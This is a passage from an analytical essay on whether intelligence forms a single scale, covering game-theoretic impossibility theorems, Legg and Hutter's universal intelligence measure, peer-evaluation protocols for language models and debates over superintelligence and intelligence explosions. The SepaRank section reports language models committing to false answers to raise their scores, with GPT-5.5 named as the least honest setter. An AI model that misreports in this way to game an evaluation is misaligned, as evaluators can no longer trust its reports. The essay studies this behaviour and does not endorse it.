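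The argument concerns systems like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. It distinguishes two kinds of program. A learning algorithm runs beforehand with practically unlimited time and computing power, and outputs a playing program, which then plays in real time on modest resources. Because playing programs have limited size and running time, there are only finitely many of them. In principle, one can therefore record the result of every program against every other in a payoff matrix, as a win (+1), a draw (0) or a loss (−1).

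The argument involves two kinds of game. Some games have a dominant program, which beats every program the other side could choose, or at least draws when both sides choose from the same programs. For example, if two players each name a number from 1 to 6 and the higher number wins, 6 is dominant. In a strongly intransitive game, such as rock-paper-scissors, every program available to either side loses to at least one program available to the other.

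An algorithm given its opponent's program in advance could look up a winning reply in the matrix. To make the contest fair, Klimenko and Klimenko let each learning algorithm read the other's source code before it chooses a program, and they call this an open-source competition. An algorithm can win by delivering a playing program that beats its opponent's, or by delivering any program and proving that the opponent will run forever without delivering one.

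Their first theorem is that no algorithm can be a universal winner, one that defeats every possible opponent, in an open-source competition over a strongly intransitive game. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a universal winner W exists. Then W always finishes and delivers a playing program, whatever code it reads.
2. Build an opponent V that starts by running a copy of W and gives that copy V's own code to read.
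3. Since W always finishes, V finds out which program W is going to field.
4. The game is strongly intransitive, so some program beats that one. V looks it up and delivers it.
5. V defeats W, so W was not a universal winner after all.

In rock-paper-scissors, V runs W, finds that W will play rock, and plays paper. W can't avoid this loss by simulating V, because V would then be simulating W simulating V, and so on without end. W would never finish, which contradicts the first step, where V ran W and got its move.

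The second theorem is an old result with a new proof. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever stop. If such a test existed, a learning algorithm could apply it to any opponent. If the opponent would never stop, the algorithm prints the test's working as proof of this, delivers any program and claims the win. If the opponent would stop, the algorithm runs it to the end, sees what it delivers and picks the reply that beats it. This algorithm would beat every opponent, which the first theorem rules out, so the test can't exist.

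The third theorem extends the result to every open-source competition, including those over games with a dominant program. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts, so for any supposed winner there is some endless computation that it can't prove is endless. An opponent can ignore the game and run that computation. The supposed winner has a dominant program ready but can't prove that its opponent will never deliver one, so the contest stays undecided. This result is much weaker than the first, since the opponent only avoids losing. The opponent is like a chess player who never makes a first move, in a tournament where the referee can't prove that he never will. The two authors limit the time for play but not for learning. If both had a deadline, as in real tournaments, the staller would lose.

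### How much the theorems rule out

A deadline would weaken the first theorem too. To run a copy of W, the opponent V has to do all of W's work and then look for a reply. If both have the same computer and deadline, and W works until the last moment, V runs out of time. So V needs W's code and more computing power than W has. Klimenko and Klimenko accept this when they say that no algorithm can control an intransitive environment unless it has an advantage in information or resources. This exception is large, because a machine that kept its code secret and had more hardware than its rivals would have both advantages.

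The theorem also doesn't specify who can play the winning reply. Suppose a game has four playing programs, and only machines can run M1, M2 and M3, while people can run only H. Each row gives one program's results.

| | Against M1 | Against M2 | Against M3 | Against H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| M2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| M3 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| H | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Every machine loses to at least one other machine, so the game is strongly intransitive and has no universal winner. People still lose to every machine. The theorem guarantees that some player beats M1, but in this game that player is another machine, M3, not a person.

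Finally, the proof assumes that W's code determines its choice. If W picks at random, V can't predict the choice by copying the code. A machine that picks M1, M2 or M3 at random, each a third of the time, breaks even on average against any of the three, even if its opponent has read its code, and it beats H every time. Klimenko and Klimenko reply that breaking even falls far short of winning every winnable game. That is true, but few people who worry about superintelligence have claimed that it would win every such game. For most of their purposes, a machine that no rival can exploit and no human can beat is enough.

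### Ismail's impossibility theorem

Mehmet Ismail, an economist at King's College London, has a theorem in which humans do hold the winning reply. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, considers games between two players who take turns and can see every move, including games in which both can gain. In his definition, a superhuman general AI meets three conditions:

- It outperforms a representative human in at least one game. To outperform someone is to have the higher expected payoff over a series of games in which the players swap roles, however long the series is.
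- The human does not outperform it in any game.
- Human experts do not judge its play to be below average in any game.

He then makes three assumptions. "Access" means that the human can read and copy the AI's source code, and so know its strategy. "Rationality" means that the human plays the best reply to that strategy. "Freedom of the Mind" means that the AI cannot copy or predict the human's brain. He proves that if all three hold, no superhuman AI exists.

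The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue while the prize grows. Suppose the game lasts up to 20 turns, and a player who stops on turn k gets k + 1 points while the other gets k − 1. On turn 20, the player can stop and get 21 points or continue and get 20, so stopping is better. The player on turn 19 can foresee this, and should therefore stop and get 20 points instead of continuing and getting 19. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the first player should stop at once and take 2 points while the other gets nothing. In experiments with long games of this type, people overwhelmingly continue at first and earn far more.

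The AI now has no good strategy. If it stops on its first move more than three quarters of the time, it averages at most 7 points in a game of 20 turns. This is below Ismail's benchmark of 10, so the experts will call its play below average. Otherwise, the human, who has read its code, can stop just before it does. For example, if the AI plans to stop on turn 12, the human stops on turn 11 and wins by 12 points to 10.

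Ismail says the result needs all three assumptions. Without Access, the human has to guess. Without Rationality, the human may play badly, and without Freedom of the Mind, the AI may predict the human first. He recommends strict regulation of digital copies of human brains and wide access to AI research.

His assumptions heavily favour the human, though. Only the human may read the opponent's mind, and a human champion whose mind could be read would fail the same test. The assumption of rationality also hides a need for a lot of computing power. A reader can't tell from the source code of a large AI system what it will do next. They would have to run a copy and then search through the possible replies, which takes far more computation than a person could do by hand.

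Under this definition, an AI that finishes the centipede game behind by 12 to 10 loses and one that finishes ahead by 2 to 0 wins, even though the loser has five times as many points. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and the goal is to collect points, the loser played better. Ismail (2024), in *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, argues that an AI deserves to be called general only if it is also superhuman in games where winning and losing have no clear definition. That is a reasonable demand, but in those games getting more than the other player is a poor measure of success.

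### When players predict each other

In all these arguments, a competitor chooses a way of playing before the game begins. But people who play rock-paper-scissors many times against the same opponent adjust as they play, looking for the opponent's habits and trying to hide their own.

In the early 2000s Darse Billings ran two programming contests in this version of the game. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and the programs had one second to play it. A program could see every earlier move in the match but nothing else that would identify its opponent. Billings had warned the entrants that the field would include some deliberately weak programs. One always played rock, another took its moves from the digits of pi, and a third played whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move.

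Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder won the first contest. It predicts the opponent's next move in several ways, such as from how often the opponent has played each move or from similar stretches earlier in the match. It builds six strategies from each prediction, to allow for an opponent who has anticipated its reply, or anticipated the reply to that reply. It then plays whichever strategy would have done best so far. Its methods also include random guessing, presumably as a fallback when an opponent sees through the others. Andrzej Nagorko won the second contest with Greenberg, which extends the same design with better pattern matching.

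Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) played 43 programs from these contests against each other in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They measured each program's average score per match and how many points it lost on average to whichever of the 43 did best against it. They also tested newer AI methods against the same field.

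| Player | Average score | Loss to worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| PopRL (trained against the 43 programs) | 258 | 11 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 |
| PhasenBott (a contest entry) | 232 | 112 |
| Chinchilla (a language model) | 201 | 46 |
| Equal random mix | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

The random mix can't really lose on average, so its 9 points are noise, and Greenberg's 4 points are too few to count as a defeat. Greenberg is about as hard to exploit as a random player. It didn't lose noticeably to anyone, and it won an average of 288 points per match against the field. Some players were clearly better than others, even though the moves form a perfect cycle and, as Lanctot and colleagues put it, in principle "there is no such thing as a 'better' strategy" in this game.

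The critics can point to other results from the same study. Greenberg did better against every opponent than only five of the other programs did, and each of the rest matched or beat its result against at least one opponent. Its lead also depends on which opponents it faces. Against opponents who all chose at random, it would average zero, and so would a program that always plays rock. People can also dispute how to weigh a program's average against its worst loss. PhasenBott has a high average but loses badly to one opponent, and it drops to seventh among the 43 when Lanctot and colleagues subtract that loss from its average. They note that other weights would suit other purposes.

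They also trained learning algorithms against one program at a time, for millions of matches. The best of these algorithms took an average of 420 points per match from its target, compared with the average of 316 that programs lost to their worst opponent in the field. This is close to what one would expect from Klimenko and Klimenko's first theorem, since an opponent who can study a program for long enough usually finds a way to beat it. But the average includes many weak programs, and the least exploitable of the 43 lost only about 5 points even to an algorithm trained against it.

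Good players in these contests predict their opponents' moves better than bad ones do, and this skill carries over to new opponents. When Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network on matches among 30 of the programs, it predicted the moves of the remaining ones 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In another test, an agent trained against 33 programs won 120 to 130 points per match from ten it had not trained against. That was well below the 220 it scored after training against the whole field, but far above zero. Chinchilla had no training in the game. The researchers described the rules, showed it the moves so far, asked it to predict the opponent's next move and played whatever beat that prediction. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, had a combined score of 155, behind only three of the 43 programs, while the smallest, with 400 million, scored −213.

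## The case for a single scale

Defenders of a single scale can accept that someone has to choose how to combine results and that winners sometimes form cycles. Some reply that intelligence is still a useful concept, as many rough concepts are. Others have written a formula meant to make that choice in a principled way, or have tried to build a ranking from tests that minds give each other.

### Intelligence and strength

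Scott Alexander (2023), a blogger, compares intelligence to physical strength in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. Everyone understands the claim that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother. It is shorthand for many claims, such as that Tyson would lift heavier weights, win at wrestling and have a firmer grip. People rarely separate these claims because they are nearly always all true or all false. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, since one might box better and the other lift more. If arm strength were unrelated to grip strength, and neither helped anyone win a fight, people could reasonably stop using the word "strength".

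Alexander thinks "intelligent" works the same way. Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he is more intelligent than Beethoven. To show that the correlations are strong enough, Alexander cites a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and one of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands. (A correlation of 1 means two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no tendency to rise together.) If the scores follow bell curves, then of two students picked at random, the one who is better at mathematics also has the better verbal score about 76% of the time. For grip strength in the two hands, the figure is about 77%.

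It is impressive that the two correlations are so close, because two hands do the same job while algebra and reading comprehension look quite different. But students take both halves of the SAT as written tests on the same day, which probably raises the correlation between their scores.

Alexander does not claim that intelligence is one thing inside the head. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs because youth, testosterone and exercise affect all the muscles, and none of these causes is strength itself. Likewise, good schooling, good nutrition and a childhood free of lead all help with both mathematics and reading. Suppose a student's verbal and mathematical scores are each the sum of four independent causes that vary equally. Schooling, nutrition and practice at taking tests contribute to both scores. The fourth cause is a love of novels for the verbal score and a love of puzzles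 for the mathematical score. Three quarters of the variation is then shared, so the correlation is 0.75. The average of the two scores would predict a third score with similar causes quite well, although none of the causes is intelligence itself.

But a prediction based on the average works only while the scores come about in the usual way. A student who spends a month memorising vocabulary will raise the verbal score but not the mathematical one. For this reason, Chilson and Schwitzgebel would not extend such predictions from people to machines. Alexander answers that mach

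 abilities have their own shared causes. Larger networks with more training data do better at many tasks at once, and GPT-4 beat GPT-2 on both halves of the SAT. He allows for exceptions, such as birds that navigate by instinct, and he doubts that a machine would surpass humans in every way, since humans don't surpass chimpanzees in every way.

He also imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid, so that anyone strong enough to open it can become stronger still. We can follow this story without an exact theory of strength, and he thinks we can likewise talk about an intelligence explosion without an exact theory of intelligence. The analogy shows that the idea is coherent, but not that it is likely. It also supports only a rough scale, which ranks people as far apart as Tyson and the grandmother but leaves many close pairs unranked.

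### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a more exact measure, a number that allows "direct comparisons between different agents on a single scale". They imagine an agent that takes actions, makes observations and receives rewards. In one example, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent should notice after a while and change its guess.

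An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward added up over every environment that a computer program can describe, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing actions.
- μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all of them. Its rules determine when rewards arrive, so the goal is part of the environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, averaged over any chance events. Legg and Hutter cap it at 1.
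- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, known as the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that needs 12 bits counts a quarter as much as one that needs 10.

Legg and Hutter could not have weighted all environments equally, because there are infinitely many, which is also why they say the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to their measure. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers, but its next value is 58. On IQ tests, 10 is the correct answer, and they take this as a sign that preferring simple explanations is part of what people mean by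 intelligence.

The ranking looks sensible for simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it can do only one thing and chess is a fairly complex environment. A basic learner, which records what reward followed each action and usually repeats the best one, scores above both, and one that also remembers its previous action scores higher still. Legg and Hutter are less sure where people would rank. They wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as we do, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from human senses.

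Because every agent gets its own number, the ranking can't contain a cycle. An agent's score also doesn't depend on which other agents are tested, whereas the scores for rock, paper and scissors did. An opponent can still appear, but only as part of an environment. However, nobody can calculate the score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to approximate it for practical tests.

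A small example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, the agent guesses coin tosses. In the second, it earns a reward whenever it switches between two buttons. In the third, it has to climb a slide for no reward before it can earn one by sliding down. Agent A picks up simple habits quickly, and agent B is better at planning.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Bits on machine 1 | Bits on machine 2 |
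|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
| Switching | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Slide | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 1 |

On machine 1 the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A scores 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.525, and B scores 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.45, so A is more intelligent. On machine 2 the weights are reversed. A then scores 0.3 and B scores 0.6, so B is more intelligent, although neither agent has changed. The two machines can run all the same programs and differ only in which ones have short codes, much as one language may have a short word for something that takes a phrase in another.

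### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the order of two agents, but they were partly reassured by a mathematical result known as invariance. Any such machine can imitate any other if it is first given a translation program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to the length of any description. This keeps the performance of prediction methods fairly stable, because a switch changes the number of errors only by a constant. It does much less to keep a ranking stable, since the order in the example above reverses even though no description changes by more than two bits.

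The ranking is sure to survive a change of machine only when the lead is large. Suppose two machines differ by at most c bits on every environment, so that no weight changes by a factor of more than 2^c. Let A's total be the sum of its weighted leads over B where A does better, and B's total the sum of its weighted leads where B does better. A is guaranteed to stay ahead if its total is more than 2^(2c) times B's. For two bits, that is 16 times. In the example, the totals on machine 1 are 0.2 and 0.125, so A's is only 1.6 times B's. If the machines could differ by ten bits, A's total would have to be more than a million times B's.

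Eight years later, Hutter helped to show how much scores can depend on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs up every computable environment and always picks the action with the best expected reward. No real machine could do that much computation, but AIXI has, by definition, the highest possible score on the reference machine it is defined with. A different reference machine can give 99% of the weight to a trap in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. One environment can have this much weight because Leike and Hutter can count every program that produces it, not just the shortest. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with a different action and then does nothing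 scores at least 0.99.

They also prove the reverse, that for any agent a computer could run, some reference machine ranks it arbitrarily close to the top, even if the agent never does anything. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as an agent acts exactly as the favoured agent would, and withholds all reward after the first departure. An agent that believes it is in this environment will conform to avoid losing reward.

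Leike and Hutter show that we can't avoid weights by ranking one agent above another only when it dominates. If two agents behave differently at some point, one computable environment leads up to that point, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's. Another does the opposite. So no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, and the order of agents in Legg and Hutter's ranking comes entirely from the weights. W from the first table would lose its lead over X if the list of tasks grew to include every task that a program could describe. This is a strong point for the pluralists, although many of the added tasks would be absurd.

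The natural reply is that nobody should use a rigged machine. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting how complicated the reference machine may be. They expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, but offered no proof. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to define one by how easily machines can imitate each other, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

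Another idea is to allow only machines that can imitate some standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short translation programs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), like Leike and Hutter's paper, points out that this only moves the problem, since someone must choose the standard machine. This restriction may not even exclude the rigged machines. A rigged machine that makes agents conform unless their prospects fall below one in a thousand needs only about ten extra bits to run ordinary programs.

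A more cautious defender could rank A above B only when A scores higher than B under every machine on some agreed list. This would often rank very unequal agents but leave close ones unranked. The result would be a partial order, not quite the single scale that Legg and Hutter promised, but it would be enough to say that a dog is more intelligent than a thermostat.

Some critics object to the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on making decisions well in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. The argument does have a gap, because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe when several explanations fit the evidence, and it does not obviously follow that success in a simple world should count for more than success in a complex one. *Intelligence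 via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that can be described in 100 bits or fewer, although almost all environments need more.

### Measuring intelligence with games

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) turns the formula into a test that researchers could use. It replaces the set of all computable environments with games, which have clear scores and which people have already designed for a wide range of skill. A game's complexity depends on its running time and the length of its description in a language for writing games. Doubling the running time counts as much as adding one bit to the description. A computer picks games at random, favouring simpler ones, and averages the agent's results. The tester can stop at any time, but a longer test gives a more accurate score.

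Schaul and colleagues also give each agent a fixed amount of time and let it decide when to stop practising and start being scored. Rewarding improvement instead would let an agent cheat by deliberately playing badly at first. Legg and Hutter reject time limits, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But in their scheme, an agent that would take a billion years to choose a move gets the same score as one that chooses the same move at once.

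They also answer the complaint about simple environments. Complex games so far outnumber simple ones that their combined weight is still substantial, and if every agent can win the easy games, the hard ones will decide the ranking. They add that people may fairly doubt the general intelligence of a mathematical genius who can't tie his shoes.

Choosing a language for describing games raises the same problem as choosing a reference machine. A description of noughts and crosses takes two pages in one existing language and six lines in another, so the game would count for far more in the second. Schaul and colleagues accept that each language favours certain kinds of game, and they propose several competitions with different languages instead of one final test. Anyone can at least inspect this bias, which is harder to do with a reference machine.

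Schaul and colleagues distinguish two kinds of score. An absolute score comes from games that an agent plays alone or against a fixed program. If every agent plays chess against the same version of Deep Blue, Deep Blue is part of the environment, and each agent's score does not depend on the other entrants. A relative score comes from games that the agents play against each other. The organisers can convert these results into Elo ratings, which give each agent one number, and use the difference between two agents' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Schaul and colleagues think the relative score may describe an agent's abilities more fully but is "not quite as objective". The critics' argument applies only to relative scores, because cycles can arise only when agents play each other.

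### Passing as another agent

In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine succeeds if people who talk to it can't tell it from a human. *What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) proposes letting any agent take the human's part. To compare A with B, a copy of B talks to an unknown partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or A pretending to be B. If B can do little better than guess which one it is talking to, A ranks at least as high as B. The idea is that A can then do whatever B can do, at least as far as B can tell.

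Mitropolsky wrote that any two agents are comparable in this way, so that if the relation were transitive, it would sort all agents into layers. But two agents are not comparable if each asks its partner for a password that only its own kind knows, because each will catch the other and neither will rank as high as the other. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, a later paper by Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), claims only a partial order, and only where the relation is transitive.

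It may seem obvious that it is. If A can do everything B can, and one of the things B can do is imitate C, then A should be able to imitate C. But A has shown only that it can fool B, and C may ask questions that B would never think of. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore need several conditions:

- When B is the judge, it sometimes tells its partner to imitate C and then questions it just as C would.
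- B's imitation of C as a judge is almost perfect.
- A imitates C at least as well when told to do so directly as when told to imitate B imitating C.

They also assume that B does no worse than guessing when it doesn't start this game within a game. Let α be B's advantage over guessing when A imitates B, and β be C's advantage when B imitates C. Let ζ be the chance that B starts the inner game, and let γ and δ be the allowances for failures of the second and third conditions. C's advantage against A is then at most α/ζ + β + γ + δ. If B starts the inner game half the time and the other four quantities are each 0.01, the limit is 0.05, so C is right at most 55% of the time. If B starts it only once in fifty games, the first term alone is 0.5, and the theorem guarantees nothing, because an advantage can't exceed 0.5. Mitropolsky and colleagues do not claim that present language models meet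 these conditions.

The researchers tried the test on nine language models from the spring of 2026, in 2,160 games. At the strictest threshold, the relation was just under 60% transitive. It became more transitive as they relaxed the threshold, but that is partly automatic, since at the loosest threshold every model ranks at least as high as every other. To get a full ranking, they scored each model by averaging its success as an imitator and as a judge. The ranking required no written test questions and was much like those on standard leaderboards, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at the top and the small Ministral 8B last.

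This is quite striking, and the best evidence for a single scale. But the score averages two abilities that aren't closely correlated. GPT-5.4 was the best imitator of the nine but only the sixth-best judge, so its rank depends on which ability you care about. In one set of 39 games against another copy of itself, it recognised the copy only seven times.

Style also matters a good deal. When Mitropolsky and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to ignore style and identity and judge only by performance on tasks, it caught imitations by the much weaker Qwen3 32B in 7 of 25 games, down from 24. Asking it to set harder problems raised this to 15. Results for most of the other pairs they tested changed less. So a model can rank below another partly because it fails to copy a style, which is a poor reason to call it less intelligent.

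Transitivity is much easier to prove when the same judge compares every pair, because the proof doesn't have to account for what a different judge might notice. But the ranking then depends on the judge. In a small trial, Claude as the judge put the models in a clear order, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 32B could not once the threshold allowed them any advantage over guessing.

### Setting each other problems

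Agents could also set each other problems, so that the test would get harder as they improved. In the simplest version, two agents take turns, and each scores when it sets a fair problem that the other can't solve. But it is hard to decide what counts as fair and who is right. Restricting the contest to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, leaves out most open-ended reasoning. An AI judge would have to be at least as capable as the contestants and hard to manipulate. Making the setter commit to an answer in advance doesn't help, because the setter could still ask, "What number am I thinking of?" It could also multiply two enormous primes and ask for the factors, which its rival has no practical way to find.

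SepaRank, a protocol from 2026, gets round this by putting each question to several solvers at once. The setter asks a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer, and each solver gives its probability that the answer is yes. Solvers earn more for accurate probabilities, and the setter earns more the further apart those probabilities are. If the setter asks whether its secret number is odd, sensible solvers all say 50%, so the setter earns nothing.

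In a first trial with eleven language models, the results had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, although there were few games and wide margins of error. The rules don't require a setter to commit to the true answer, and the designers found that false commitments earned 2.4 times as much as honest ones. GPT-5.5 had the best score and was also the least honest setter. Some solvers responded by studying their rivals instead of the questions. One noticed that a particular setter always committed to yes when asking about the current year, whether or not yes was the true answer, so the solver answered yes with full confidence.

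Predicting a rival in this way takes some intelligence, as it did in the rock-paper-scissors contests. But a model's score then depends on which rivals it has to predict, so a new entrant could change how the others rank. With Legg and Hutter's formula, the ranking changes only if someone changes the reference machine.

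## The case that superintelligence needs no single scale

Legg and Hutter tried to supply the scale that critics say is missing, but other writers think forecasts about superintelligence don't need one. They developed much of their case in reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the year it came out.

In his review *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with one well-defined value. Bostrom writes equations for its growth and describes their solutions. Davis expected Bostrom to reply that this was only a simplification, but thought that reply inadequate because Bostrom's argument depends heavily on the simplification. Without it, Bostrom has much less reason to expect machines to pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

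Davis grants that some things related to intelligence, such as processing speed and memory size, can each be measured by a single number. But without a useful measure of animal intelligence, nobody knows how they relate to intelligence across animals. Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, points out that Einstein and the village idiot are very close in intelligence compared with a human and a mouse. Davis agrees, but he denies that engineers will therefore get from an average person to Einstein faster than they got from mouse to human. The smaller step could take longer because we know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about what all people share.

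The philosopher Vincent Müller made a similar charge in the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. He wrote that Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil "seem to assume" that intelligence has one dimension and that all intelligent agents form a total order. The section on superintelligence in the revised version, from about early 2026, no longer contains this sentence.

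The charge misrepresents what Bostrom believes. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage in which he rejects both IQ scores and Elo ratings as measures of superhuman AI. He says that if we learned a future machine had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. It might have special tricks for answering IQ questions and less general intelligence than a normal adult.

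In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Rob Bensinger replies to Davis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He quotes another passage, in which Bostrom says that one could instead "represent a cognitive ability profile as a hypersurface in a multidimensional space". That is, a mind would have a separate level for each ability and no overall score.

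But Davis had predicted that Bostrom would disown the assumption, and objected that the argument requires it anyway. Whether it does depends on what the argument is meant to prove.

### Three claims about superintelligence

Someone who warns of superintelligence may mean that machines will be better than us at everything, that they will be better at the abilities that bring power, or that their abilities will grow without limit, and each claim requires different things to be true.

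| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Better than humans at everything | Dominance over humans across an agreed list of tasks |
| Better at the abilities that bring power | A lead in a few abilities, and evidence that those abilities are enough |
| Growing without limit | A quantity with a unit, so that someone can plot it against time |

A machine that is better at everything must also be better at whatever brings power, though perhaps by too little to matter. But a machine can have that advantage without being better at everything. A program that could break into almost any computer but couldn't follow a recipe or tell a joke wouldn't be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, though most people would still worry about it.

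How fast a machine improves is also a separate question from whether it is superintelligent. Its abilities may double every year and still be far below ours, or it may far exceed us but have stopped improving.

### Better at everything

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered Kevin Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He was willing to grant all of Kelly's main claims, including that intelligence has many dimensions and that no mind is truly general. He argued that superintelligence could still exist, because it only has to outperform humans and doesn't have to be limitless or humanlike.

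Felten's example is playing center field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at each skill, so we can say they are vastly better center fielders than he is without deciding how much each skill counts.

A reader reasonably objected that we know which skills make up center fielding and can measure them fairly objectively, and asked whether we can do the same for intelligence. The rules of baseball determine what a center fielder has to do, but no rules determine what a mind has to do, so people who claim that a machine dominates us must first say which tasks they mean. They could list all the mental work that people now do for pay. The list would be long but finite, and a machine could in principle do better than people at everything on it.

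Felten also concludes that if machine intelligence goes on consisting of many separate abilities, machines will overtake us gradually, one ability at a time, and there will be no particular day on which they become smarter than humans. Strict dominance is false until they have overtaken us in every ability, and it will stay false if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that we will always keep a lead in some ability. Bostrom's "virtually all" makes the claim easier to satisfy, but it requires someone to decide how many exceptions are too many.

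### Growing without limit

Davis's charge is strongest against forecasts of growth. In Bostrom's model, a machine's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the optimization power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, explains optimization power as quality-adjusted design effort, and recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If designers supply ten units of effort a month and each unit of intelligence takes five, intelligence rises by two units a month. Once the machine does much of the design work itself, each gain in its intelligence also adds to the effort, and growth speeds up.

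In one of Bostrom's illustrations, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, is a thousand times greater before 18 months have passed, and becomes infinite at exactly 18 months. Bensinger replies that Bostrom offers the equations behind this only as an illustration and says physical limits would intervene. But the illustration still requires intelligence to be a quantity, since an ability profile can't double unless someone defines what doubling it means.

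In a 1996 article that he later marked as obsolete, Yudkowsky gave a simple version of the argument that something could become infinite in a limited time. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are computers, their first doubling takes two years. They then work twice as fast, and they speed up again with each doubling, so the next three doublings take one year, six months and three months. However many doublings there are, together they take less than four years.

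In the forum post, the writer suggests keeping Bostrom's equation but treating intelligence as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each ability. Abilities could then differ in recalcitrance and improve at different rates. The writer admits that Bostrom doesn't do this, and that doing so would have strengthened his chapter on growth. The writer still expects intelligence to rise fast, unless the abilities that matter for design hit a bottleneck.

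That exception is important. Suppose a machine takes 12 months to redesign itself, spending six months writing programs and six running experiments, and each redesign makes it twice as fast at programming. Its experiments might also become twice as fast each time, or they might always take six months.

| Redesign | Both halves speed up | Only programming speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
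| Second | 6 months | 9 months |
| Third | 3 months | 7.5 months |
| Fourth | 1.5 months | 6.75 months |
| First ten together | Just under 24 months | About 72 months |

In the first version, any number of further redesigns would fit into the last day of the second year. In the second version, each further redesign takes at least six months. So Davis is right that a very sudden rise depends on treating intelligence as one thing, or at least on all the abilities that matter for design rising together. But having several abilities delays the rise without preventing it, since even in the second version the machine programs about a thousand times faster after six years than at the start.

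### An explosion without intelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers had addressed this problem four years before Davis raised it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first sets out Good's argument on the assumption that every system has some measurable level of intelligence. He then restates it for readers who think no such thing exists. All he needs, he says, is two specific capacities, G and H, and three assumptions about them:

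1. G amplifies itself. Any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have G.
2. We can create systems with more G than we have.
3. H is something we care about, and a large enough increase in G can always produce a certain small increase in H.

It follows that G will explode, and H with it, unless something prevents this, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Chalmers suggests that G could be programming ability and H some particular kind of reasoning. It is reasonable to think that we can build a better programmer than ourselves, that it could build a better one still, and that better programmers will tend to be better at various kinds of reasoning.

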